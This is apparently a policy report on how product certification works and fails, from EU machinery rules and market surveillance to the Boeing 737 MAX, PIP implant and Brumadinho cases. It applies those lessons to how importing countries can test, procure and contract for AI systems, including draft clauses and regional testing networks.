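Medicines normally need a regulator's approval before sale, but most machines go on sale with only the manufacturer's own declaration that they meet the rules. An outside assessor must check some more dangerous products, such as aircraft and breast implants. In several of the best-known failures, the assessor depended on the company it was checking, and people in the company's home country faced the same danger as people abroad.

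### The maker's own declaration

To sell a machine in the EU, the manufacturer checks it against the legal health and safety requirements, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Machinery Directive* (2018) asked manufacturers which procedures they had used in the previous five years. On average, they had assessed about 90% of their products themselves. Notified bodies had examined the design of another 8% and approved the manufacturer's whole quality system for the remaining 2%. These are estimates from a survey, but industry associations and notified bodies described a similar pattern.

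The EU doesn't always require an outside assessor, even for the 23 categories of machinery it considered more dangerous, which include chainsaws and vehicle lifts. A manufacturer can declare such a machine compliant without one if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The EU's AI Act uses a similar rule for biometric systems.

Lawmakers justify this by arguing that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best. A manufacturer with that knowledge can be expected to find faults but may not report them, so the system depends on public authorities testing some of the machines afterwards.

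Buyers abroad may read more into the CE mark than it means. In the Commission's survey, 73% of the 33 respondents who answered the question said that the mark was to a large extent also a recognised quality certificate outside the EU.

### What market surveillance finds

In late 2016 and early 2017, ten authorities from nine EU countries collected 100 handheld circular saws and sent them to a Slovenian laboratory. Joint Action 2015's *Final Technical Report, Power Tools 2, Handheld electrical circular saws* (2018) reports that 51 saws passed and 49 failed. Of the saws that failed, 25 had faults only in their markings, warnings or instructions, and 24 had technical faults. Ten saws failed when the laboratory dropped them, and a couple could have electrocuted the user through a broken casing.

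The inspectors also read the manufacturers' declarations. In 19 cases the declaration didn't name the person responsible for compiling the technical file, and in 23 it described the saw incompletely. A buyer without a laboratory could have found these gaps in a few minutes, although a complete declaration wouldn't show that the saw was safe.

Other campaigns found even more failures. PROSAFE (2014), a network of European surveillance authorities, reported faults in 68% of its lawnmower tests, just under half of them major. In JACOP, a later joint campaign covering products from toys to dental implants, 268 of 407 products failed at least one requirement. Of the products bought online, 23% met every requirement, compared with 39% of those from physical shops.

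None of these figures measures the share of faulty products on the market, because inspectors look for products they expect to fail. For the saws, they used checklists to select models that already showed signs of a problem. A "failure" can also be minor. In the JACOP campaign, all 17 electric motors met the legal efficiency requirements, but 15 lacked some of the required product information.

Third-party assessment doesn't reliably prevent faults either. When 13 EU countries tested chainsaws and vehicle lifts, they found significantly more technical faults in products whose design a notified body had examined than in products the manufacturers had assessed themselves. Every product without a technical fault was self-assessed. The European Commission concluded that outside assessment was no more effective at ensuring safety than the manufacturer's own checks.

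That conclusion is too strong, because manufacturers didn't choose their procedure at random. Those who had fully applied the harmonised standards could assess their own products, and the rest needed a notified body. If the laboratories tested against the same standards, the machines certified by a notified body would have failed more often even if they were just as safe. Manufacturers of doubtful machines may also have wanted a certificate to reassure customers. Still, a buyer should not assume that a certified chainsaw is safer than a self-declared one.

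The same applies to child car seats, which need official approval before sale in Europe. Eleven of the 12 seats that JACOP tested failed crash tests or other technical checks. The results don't show whether the approving authorities missed the faults or the manufacturers changed the seats after approval.

Inspections are also rare. In 19 EU countries, authorities carried out an average of 7,168 machinery inspections a year between 2010 and 2013, or about 13 for every 100 companies in the sector. Sweden carried out 1,904 a year, Italy 103 and Latvia 22. About three-quarters of the businesses consulted had not had a machinery inspection in five years. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) still give a lack of resources as a reason for weak enforcement.

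Testing is also slow. The authorities began preparing the saw project in April 2016, and the laboratory finished in August 2017. To save money, it tested one saw of each model and cut the endurance test from 50,000 cycles to 5,000. A saw bought at the start was probably still typical of its model at the end, but an AI provider could have replaced its software several times in those 16 months.

### What the new Machinery Regulation changes

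On 20 January 2027, a new EU regulation replaces the Machinery Directive and makes third-party assessment compulsory for six categories of product, listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover machine learning systems that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", either as safety components or built into machinery. An example might be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a machine when someone comes too close.

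For these categories, following a harmonised standard no longer lets the manufacturer avoid a notified body. This makes the rule stricter than the AI Act's rules for systems that rank job applicants or welfare claims, which providers assess themselves. But when a learning system is built into a machine, the rule applies only to that system, so a notified body doesn't necessarily examine the rest of the machine. It is also unclear how far "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before sale. An official guide is being prepared, but it won't be binding.

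The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) also requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover software changes that it already plans when it sells the machine. Anyone who later changes the machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan must carry out a new conformity assessment if the change creates a danger that needs significant new protective measures. A factory that retrains a safety system on its own data could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties.

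The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act moved the detailed requirements for AI in machinery out of it. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Until then, the general safety requirements apply, and manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because workers can die if such systems fail. Whether protection weakens depends mostly on what the Commission writes. The compulsory third-party assessment remains either way.

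### One test report for many countries

Tractor testing is a long-running example of countries sharing test results. The OECD's tractor codes date from 1959 and set out how to measure things such as pulling power, noise and the strength of the frame that protects the driver if the tractor rolls over. The procedure works like this:

1. A manufacturer has a tractor tested at an official station in a participating country.
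2. The station follows the OECD code and writes a report in a standard format.
3. A coordinating centre checks the report for the OECD.
4. Once the OECD has approved the report, the manufacturer can use it in the other participating countries.

India and China take part in the scheme although neither is an OECD member. Each participating country keeps its own rules and can decide which tractors farmers may buy, using the test report as evidence instead of repeating the test.

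The codes work well partly because the results hold almost anywhere. In the rollover test, the laboratory applies a set load to the frame and checks that it doesn't bend into the space around the driver. A steel frame that passes in Italy will be just as strong in Kenya. But the accuracy of TB software depends on the patients, so a shared report on it would have to describe the patients it was tested on in much more detail than a tractor report describes the field.

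The OECD codes were less useful to many Asian farmers, who use small machines instead of large tractors. The Asian and Pacific Network for Testing of Agricultural Machinery (ANTAM), coordinated by a United Nations centre in Beijing, has therefore written codes for machines such as two-wheeled power tillers, knapsack sprayers and rice transplanters. It also trains test engineers from its member countries. It aims for one station's report to be enough for the whole region, but using the codes is voluntary and each government decides whether to accept a report.

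ANTAM is a useful model for AI because its members chose the machines their own farmers use and wrote tests for them, rather than only adopting tests designed for richer countries. Countries in East Africa could do the same for Kiswahili farming chatbots, with each country contributing questions about its own crops.

### Inspection before shipment

Since 2005, the standards bodies of Kenya and Nigeria have appointed private companies to check many products in the country of export rather than on arrival. A company looks at the test reports and, where required, at the goods themselves. If the goods meet the importing country's standards, it issues a certificate that the importer shows to customs. The exporter normally pays the company.

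Inspecting goods before export moves the work to countries with more laboratories, but the standards body then has to check the inspectors. A low rejection rate could mean that exporters send good products or that inspectors are careless. To find out which, an auditor would have to retest a random sample of certified goods after they arrive.

There is better evidence on an older type of inspection, in which governments hired private companies to check the value of imports so that customs officials couldn't take bribes to understate it. Dean Yang's *Integrity for Hire* (2008) compared countries before and after they started such programmes. Revenue from import duties grew faster afterwards, while revenue from other taxes didn't, and the gain exceeded the programmes' cost. In a separate study, Yang found that when the Philippines extended inspections to smaller shipments, importers switched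 to another way of avoiding duty.

These studies measured tax revenue rather than safety, but they suggest that foreign inspectors can help an importing government that hires them, and that sellers look for routes the inspectors don't cover. For AI, the main such route is the internet, because a hospital can start using a cloud service without anything passing through customs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

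Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor made software called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled.

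Boeing is an American company, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for certifying the design. US law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on its behalf, and the FAA left much of the work on the MAX to Boeing. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, increasing the most it could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials didn't know this. An international team of regulators that reviewed the certification in 2019 found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so it couldn't properly judge Boeing's assessment of the system. The pilots' manual didn't explain MCAS at all.

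Indonesia and Ethiopia relied on the FAA's certificate, as international aviation rules allow, and did not repeat the assessment of the design. The European regulator, EASA, had far more engineers but also accepted the MAX in 2017 without discovering the problem. A larger budget would therefore not necessarily have protected Indonesia and Ethiopia, because the report they relied on was missing the important information.

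Indonesian investigators found other causes of the first crash, including a badly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance. After that crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. It also estimated internally that without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

After the second crash, regulators acted in this order:

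| Date in March 2019 | Who acted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China, then Indonesia | Two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off |
| 12 | EASA, Britain, Australia, India and others | The same similarities, as a precaution |
| 13 | Canada, then the United States | Satellite tracking showed similar flight paths; the FAA also cited evidence from the wreckage |

China had no access to the flight recorders and no proof that the two crashes had the same cause. The FAA had more data and knew more about the design, and on 12 March it still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. China was right to act first, because grounding an aircraft for a few days does much less harm than another crash. A health ministry could apply the same reasoning to imported software if it has a safe alternative, but switching off a TB reader can harm patients if no radiologist is available.

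Foreign authorities relied less on the FAA when they decided whether the MAX could fly again. EASA reviewed the flight controls itself, sent its own pilots on test flights and asked for further improvements to how the aircraft measures its angle to the airflow. It approved the aircraft's return in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, with some extra conditions. Canada also did its own review. In China, passenger flights did not resume until January 2023. EASA also said it would examine later American designs more closely.

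In these checks, EASA examined only the parts of American aircraft where the design was new and a mistake could be catastrophic. A small importing country can't copy EASA's test flights, but it can ask which parts of an AI system the foreign assessor examined and which the provider assessed for itself.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women in dozens of countries. The approved design used medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial gel. The French regulator stopped sales in 2010 after an inspection, and a French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

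The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body. European law required it to examine the design documents and audit PIP's quality system, but not to test implants routinely. According to the EU Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP hid the industrial gel before the visits. Comparing how much approved gel PIP had bought with how many implants it had made could have revealed the fraud.

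Courts have disagreed about the certifier's responsibility. In a case brought by a German patient, the EU Court held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they saw signs that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left compensation to national law. The patient then lost her case, but in 2020 Germany's highest civil court ruled that notified bodies can in principle owe patients damages. In France, lower courts reached opposite conclusions, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the women.

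The EU has since required notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits of the makers of many medical devices at least once every five years. These audits address a weakness that better design documents couldn't have fixed, because PIP's documents described a safe implant and the company was making a different one.

### Brumadinho and TÜV SÜD

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to the Brazilian company Vale. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable. Brazilian rules required a stability declaration every year.

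TÜV SÜD's engineers had to calculate whether the dam could withstand the forces on it. The main danger was liquefaction, in which wet mining waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Engineers express the safety margin as a ratio of strength to load, so a ratio of 1 means the dam is about to fail. Brazilian investigators found that TÜV SÜD had calculated a ratio of about 1.09 for liquefaction. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but the engineers still signed off on the dam.

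So TÜV SÜD was aware of the problem. In emails that investigators obtained, its engineers worried that the dam would not pass and that Vale would press them to sign. Prosecutors say that another firm had refused to certify the dam before Vale turned to TÜV SÜD, which also did paid consulting work for Vale. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and says that the declaration complied with the Brazilian rules of the time.

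In January 2020 Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide, and both companies with environmental crimes. Relatives of victims and the town of Brumadinho also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich. Six years after the dam collapsed, no court had given a final judgment on the certifier's responsibility.

The EU's new machinery rules would forbid part of this arrangement. A notified body can't offer consulting that might conflict with its independence, and its managers' pay can't depend on the number of assessments it carries out or their results. But the manufacturer still chooses the notified body and pays its fee, so a body that often refuses certificates could lose clients.

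### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether this dependence matters. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The researchers worked with the state regulator for two years and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the usual system. In the other, they changed four things:

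- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings were just under the limit, as one would expect if auditors were inventing plausible numbers.

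Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups also reported more honestly under the new system, so the difference wasn't due to better auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

This is the best evidence in this area because the researchers randomly chose which factories got the new system. Its main limitation is that they changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve alone. The honest reports also went to a regulator that could penalise the worst polluters, so a country that cannot punish an AI provider might get more accurate reports without getting better systems.

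A much larger but weaker study supports the finding about payment. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined thousands of audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Who paid was not decided at random, so the factories that paid may have differed in other ways.

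Central payment should be possible for AI, because a ministry could collect a fee from every bidder and choose the tester itself. Repeat checks would be cheaper than they were in Gujarat, since a second assessor can run the same X-rays through the same version of the software without visiting a factory. Random assignment would be harder because it needs several competent auditors, and many importing countries would struggle to find even one.

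### Why disasters are a poor guide to failure rates

Certification failures such as the PIP breast implants and the Brumadinho dam get more attention than certified devices and dams that don't fail, so a list of disasters can show how certification fails but not how often. Airlines around the world had relied on American certificates for decades before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and many American designs had flown safely in countries that never assessed them.

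Even when accidents fall, it is hard to tell whether safety rules are the reason. In the EU, accidents among people who operate and assemble machines fell by 46% between 2008 and 2013. The European Commission could not link this to the rules on machinery, because the data didn't distinguish accidents caused by unsafe machines from those caused by users' mistakes.

Many failures also go unrecorded. PIP sold its implants for years before anyone stopped it, and false pollution reports in Gujarat caused no single event that would have attracted attention. AI that misses a few more TB cases than it should could also go unnoticed, because each case would look like an ordinary late diagnosis.

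A regulator could measure the failure rate by retesting certified products chosen at random. If it tested 200 and none had a serious fault, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.5%. It could do the same for products with a domestic certificate and compare the two rates. The European tests of saws, lawnmowers and toys can't be used this way because the inspectors chose products that looked suspicious.

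### Was the problem that the certifier was foreign?

In most of these cases, the causes would have existed without any border between the certifier and the people at risk:

| Case | Main weakness | Role of foreignness |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | The FAA delegated checks to Boeing and lacked information about MCAS | Moderate: foreign regulators knew even less |
| PIP | Announced visits, and no check of the implants | Small: French women received the same implants |
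| Brumadinho | Pressure from a client that chose and paid the certifier | Small: local staff applied Brazilian rules |
| Gujarat, usual system | Auditors depended on the factories | None |
| European lifeboats | The required tests left out a realistic situation | None |

The lifeboats are the clearest example of a scope that was too narrow. They had met the international rules on stability, but JACOP then tested them lightly loaded with the weight on one side, as can happen when people climb aboard. Five of six failed, and one posed a serious risk of capsizing or flooding. The rules didn't require this test, so the certifiers had not necessarily done anything wrong. The surveillance authorities plan to tell the International Maritime Organization about the gap.

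Replacing foreign certifiers with local ones would not fix any of these weaknesses. If clients chose and paid a certifier in Nairobi, it would face the same pressure that TÜV SÜD's engineers faced in Brazil, and perhaps more if a few large companies provided most of its work. It could also miss the same problems if it used the same narrow test.

Distance from the certifier still causes problems. Indonesia and Ethiopia saw only what the FAA and Boeing passed on, and they had little influence over how the FAA worked. Victims may also have to sue in another country, as families from Brumadinho did in Munich. Countries that import AI have the same problems, and must also allow for differences between populations, which matter much less for aircraft.

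But having several independent authorities also helped in the MAX case. If every country had waited for the FAA, the aircraft would have flown for two more days, and perhaps longer without the pressure from abroad. China and Indonesia had relied on an American certificate to let the MAX in, but they kept the legal power to ground it.

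## How can importers obtain access to systems and share the cost of testing?

Few importing countries have laws that force a foreign provider to open its system to testers, so their best chance of getting access is to make payment conditional on it. They can share software, methods and some test data with other countries, but each still needs test cases from its own population and has to make its own decisions.

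### Purchases, licences and grants

A ministry about to sign a purchase contract can ask for things that no law entitles it to. How much it gets depends largely on whether it could buy from someone else. WHO had approved six TB readers by June 2025, so a hospital can drop a supplier that refuses a test. Only a few companies sell the most capable language models, but for simpler tasks a ministry can often use an open-weight model, which it can download and test without anyone's permission. Dias warns that open weights bring their own risks, such as new faults after someone modifies the model.

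Licence conditions also cover private clinics and banks. They work best when they apply to the deployer, which has an office and a licence in the country, because a cloud service never passes through customs. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates takes this approach by telling the firms it licenses to have their AI suppliers reviewed. ACCORD, a South African organisation that works on conflict resolution, wants an Africa-wide licensing system for the import and use of AI surveillance technology that has both civilian and military uses. ACCORD would leave enforcement to the African Union's committee of intelligence and security services, which is an odd choice because those services are among the most likely buyers of the technology.

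Development banks and foundations can set conditions too. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year, concentrated in about a dozen institutions. As far as they know, none of these makes independent evaluation a binding condition, and the World Bank's environmental and social rules for borrowers don't mention AI at all. They propose five conditions that would fit a grant, a loan or a purchase contract:

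- The project budget pays for independent evaluation, with more of it for systems that have more power over people.
- Evaluators study the system's effects on people instead of the model, with help from communities and local experts.
- The funder adds AI risks to the checks it already makes on applicants and projects.
- The parties agree on publication before there are any results to hide.
- The money goes to tests and data that work with any company's model.

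There are precedents for attaching conditions to funding. When research funders tied grant payments to free public access to papers, compliance rose above 80%. The Equator Principles, which banks adopted in 2003, require borrowers to assess environmental and social impacts, and a profession of assessors then grew up in developing countries. The Equator Principles are the better comparison because auditing an AI system is much harder than uploading a paper.

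Funders' conditions don't cover what a ministry buys with its own money, and a funder may also have ties to a supplier. In May 2026 the Gates Foundation and Anthropic announced a $200 million partnership that offers grants, technical support and credits for using Anthropic's models to health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect it to fund useful services, but they worry that many of these will depend on one company's model, be tested on that company's own benchmarks and have an uncertain future once the subsidy ends. A ministry that receives such an offer should find out what the service would cost without the subsidy before it builds anything.

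### Six clauses in plain words

A buyer could start from the wording below and have a local lawyer adapt it. The numbers of days are suggestions.

| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Test access | Before the first payment and after every update, the buyer, or a tester it chooses, may run the system on its own cases and see the full scores. The supplier may not see, keep or train on those cases. |
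| Fixed version | The supplier will deliver the version and settings named in the annex and will support them for 24 months. It will not change either without the buyer's written consent, except to fix an urgent security fault. |
| Notice of changes | The supplier will give 60 days' notice of any other change, list what is different, and provide results for the old and new versions on the same cases. The old version will stay available until the buyer has tested the new one. |
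| Incident reports | Within three days of learning of it, the supplier will tell the buyer about any fault, anywhere in the world, that could cause serious harm in the buyer's use. The same applies if an authority suspends or withdraws a certificate. |
| Publication | The buyer may publish its methods and results. The supplier has 30 days to correct errors and point out trade secrets or security risks, but it cannot veto publication. |
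| Exit | If the system misses the agreed pass mark or the supplier breaks these terms, the buyer may stop using it and stop paying at once. The supplier will hand over all records in a usable format and help with the move for 90 days. |

The buyer can enforce the other clauses mainly because the exit clause lets it end the contract. But a hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to read X-rays would struggle to use that clause, so buyers also need a plan for working without the system.

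Public buyers in Europe already have contract templates. Amsterdam's standard terms for buying algorithms require the supplier to explain technical details to the city's auditors, but let it keep trade secrets from the public. A group of European public buyers later used these terms as a basis for voluntary model clauses.

Governments rarely publish signed AI contracts, so the best evidence of what suppliers will accept is what they have already done. TB software companies have accepted *test access* on demanding terms, including FIND's rule that they lose access to the machines after installing their products. Robot Laura's developer gave auditors patient records and outcomes. Large language model companies commonly sell *fixed versions* with a date in the name, but they retire them on their own schedule. Anthropic, for example, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires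 a model, which may be too short for a ministry that must test a replacement in three languages.

*Notice of changes* is weak for TB software, because developers offer little guidance on how versions differ. *Incident reports* tend to go to the supplier's own government. In October 2026 an American task force said that AI developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but that doesn't entitle a hospital in Mozambique to a copy of the reports. *Publication* meets the most resistance. Anthropic keeps the right to redact reviews by METR, and buyers can also withhold results, as the institutions that commissioned the child-welfare audit did. There is hardly any public evidence on exit terms.

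A small hospital is unlikely to get all six clauses from a large cloud company, which normally offers the same terms to everyone. The hospital should probably insist on testing before payment and on the right to stop. If it wants the other clauses, it should probably buy through a national or regional tender.

### A proposal for buyers of AI-enabled weapons

The most detailed recent plan for joint conditions concerns weapons. George Gor and Kofi Yeboah wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises it. African governments that buy AI-enabled weapons have to rely on suppliers' claims about how a system identifies targets, when it holds fire and whether its safeguards stay on. One study found that the African Union and 19 African countries acquired 167 drone systems with autonomous features between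 2000 and 2024, though not all necessarily use AI.

Gor and Yeboah want African buyers to agree on the same terms:

1. Before the sale, the supplier declares which functions are autonomous and what limits apply to targeting, and gives the buyer access to its test evidence.
2. Assessors check the system on delivery and again after each update.
3. The supplier reports incidents and important changes.
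4. The buyer can suspend or end the contract if a claim turns out to be false.

Regional assessors would examine the systems under controlled access, so a supplier would not have to disclose its secrets to every customer. Soldiers and others could report targeting errors or unauthorised use through a protected channel. Gor and Yeboah cite the African Commission on Nuclear Energy as a precedent for pooled verification. The precedent is only partial, because the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out nuclear inspections and had decades of experience before the African commission existed.

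If importing governments negotiated joint terms, they would have more leverage and could share the cost of assessment. But according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?*, Turkey alone controls nearly two-thirds of the world market for armed drones, which may limit that leverage. A government at war may also accept any terms that get it drones quickly, which gives the supplier less reason to accept stricter terms from other buyers. Joint terms are therefore more likely to work for routine purchases in peacetime.

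Argüello (2026), in a brief on military AI, also warns of dependence on private suppliers. Her recommendations include secure decommissioning, which few buyers of military or civilian AI plan for.

### When suppliers or governments refuse

Companies sometimes withhold products because of regulation. In 2024 Meta kept its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable rules. Other companies comply, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023. It blocked ChatGPT there after an order from the data protection authority, made changes and restored the service about a month later. Both markets are rich, and a company would lose much less by leaving a small, poor one.

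The supplier's government can also interrupt supply. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (AsiaOne, 2026). By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026). A contract cannot make a supplier break its own country's rules, but it can at least require the supplier to warn the buyer of such an order and keep the older version running.

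Governments may also retaliate through trade. Dias notes that the EU's AI Act led to threats of tariffs because it requires foreign companies to provide documents and assess their systems. Most developing countries have less economic power than the EU to resist such threats, especially if they rely on foreign aid. Conditions in a purchase contract are safer than a general law because they apply only to companies that choose to bid, but a determined trading partner could still object to them.

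Privacy laws can block access to evidence even when everyone wants to cooperate. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act bars companies from giving foreign authorities people's private communications, even anonymised ones, unless the countries have a suitable agreement. A regulator investigating harmful chatbot answers might therefore be unable to get the conversations from the provider. The deployer can partly avoid this problem by keeping its own record of questions and answers from the first day, provided users know and local privacy law allows it.

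### Britain's dependence on consent

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the world's best-funded AI testing institutes, but it depends on the goodwill of American companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI tests many frontier models before release but has no legal power to demand access to them.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them (Reuters, in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The administration reversed its request in October, after 17 days.

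On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He said it would be a challenge if Britain legislated and, as a result, "lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that a country with AI rules but no companies to apply them to is no better off than one that has every company and no rules. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator were created. In September the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), had told Parliament's business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

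Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs from three parties, identifies ten gaps in regulation, including the lack of powers to access models, verify safety claims independently and stop a dangerous system. The MPs expect AI to spread through the economy only if people trust it, so they think safety rules help growth. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, has also called for testing before release to become the norm.

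The events of September support both sides. Reynolds is right that Britain's access depends on decisions in Washington. But Britain lost its access without having passed any law, so avoiding legislation doesn't keep that access safe. A legal duty would give companies a reason to submit models before selling them in Britain. If the American government told them not to submit models, though, they would probably delay the British release, and Britain would have neither the test nor the product.

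Reynolds's argument is strongest for the most advanced models, which have few substitutes and which Britain wants to see early, and much weaker for ordinary products. A duty to report incidents involving a hospital's TB reader, or to let the hospital test it, gives OpenAI no reason to leave the country. Importing countries could start with such duties and leave requirements for the most advanced models to a larger group of countries acting together.

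### What countries can share

In July 2026, UK AISI listed ten members of the international network of AI institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven. The network took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. Kenya is the only developing country in the network by Dias's count. India and China are not members, although both have AI safety bodies.

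Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes try out tests together and write guidance. Their first pilot, in November 2024, was a proof of concept led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Anyone can use the published guidance for free, so a country outside the network mainly misses the chance to influence it and regular contact with experienced testers. Two recent papers by members should help importers. The Singaporean institute's paper explains how to test a whole system rather than a model, and the Canadian institute's paper discusses which results evaluators should publish and which could help attackers.

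Test software is the easiest thing to share. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free program for running and scoring tests of language models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain to keep funding it so that new assurance firms don't have to build their own. The German agency GIZ and Eticas have also published their assessment method, with question sets and worked examples. A shared program saves months of coding, but importers still need questions about local clinics and people to grade the answers in the local language.

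In February 2025, a Singaporean government agency and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Some participants found their own partners and the foundation matched others. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists the pairs, though three of the deployers are anonymous. Advai, a British firm, tested a scam and fact checker from the Singaporean group CheckMate, and SoftServe tested a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports.

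About half of the 33 organisations were from Singapore, and the rest came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The pilot therefore gives little evidence about how pairing would work in a poor country. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes its successor. To qualify, an application must contain a large language or multimodal model, and testing it must teach the organisers something new. Each test lasts up to three months and ends with a published report but no regulatory approval. A clinic chatbot in Kiswahili might qualify, but a TB reader trained only on X-rays would not.

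Regional laboratories for testing AI are still mostly an idea. Suppose five countries each contribute X-rays from 60 people with confirmed TB. A test on all 300 would measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 7.6 points for a test on one country's 60. The pooled figure would reliably rule out bad products, but it could hide poor results in one country. If privacy laws prevent the images from crossing borders, the laboratory could send the same version of the software to each country and collect only the numbers of cases found and missed.

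Health regulators could organise this through networks they already have, such as East Africa's joint reviews and the African Medicines Agency. These networks would suit TB software, but not welfare scores.

| Arrangement | What a member receives | What remains national |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | A say in guidance, joint exercises, expert contacts | Choosing what to test, legal powers |
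| Open test software | Free code and ready-made tests | Computing, local questions, graders |
| Singapore's sandbox | A specialist tester and a published report | Approval, correcting faults, monitoring |
| Regional laboratory (proposed) | Results from a larger set of cases | Local cases, thresholds, the decision to buy |
| Health regulators' networks | Joint reviews and inspection reports | Registration, monitoring, recalls |

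Other networks offer training and policy advice, but these do not replace a laboratory. The UN-supported AI Capacity Development Network started in July 2026, with a centre at JKUAT, a Kenyan university, as a founding member. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor et al., 2026) describes an OECD toolkit that helps Southeast Asian governments decide which AI policies to adopt and in what order.

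### A small agency's year

In this example, a new agency has five staff in a country whose public bodies use 40 imported AI systems. Everything in the example is an assumption except figures repeated from earlier sections. Each employee costs $30,000 a year, including overheads, and works 220 days, so the agency has 1,100 staff days a year.

From January to March, the staff sort the systems by asking what happens if each one is wrong, how many people it affects, and whether anyone would notice and could correct the mistake. Six systems could cause people to lose their lives, liberty or income, including a TB reader, a welfare score and a chatbot that answers patients' questions. Fourteen could cause moderate harm. The other 20, such as a program that transcribes meetings, need only a named version, a contact for complaints and a short check of the contract.

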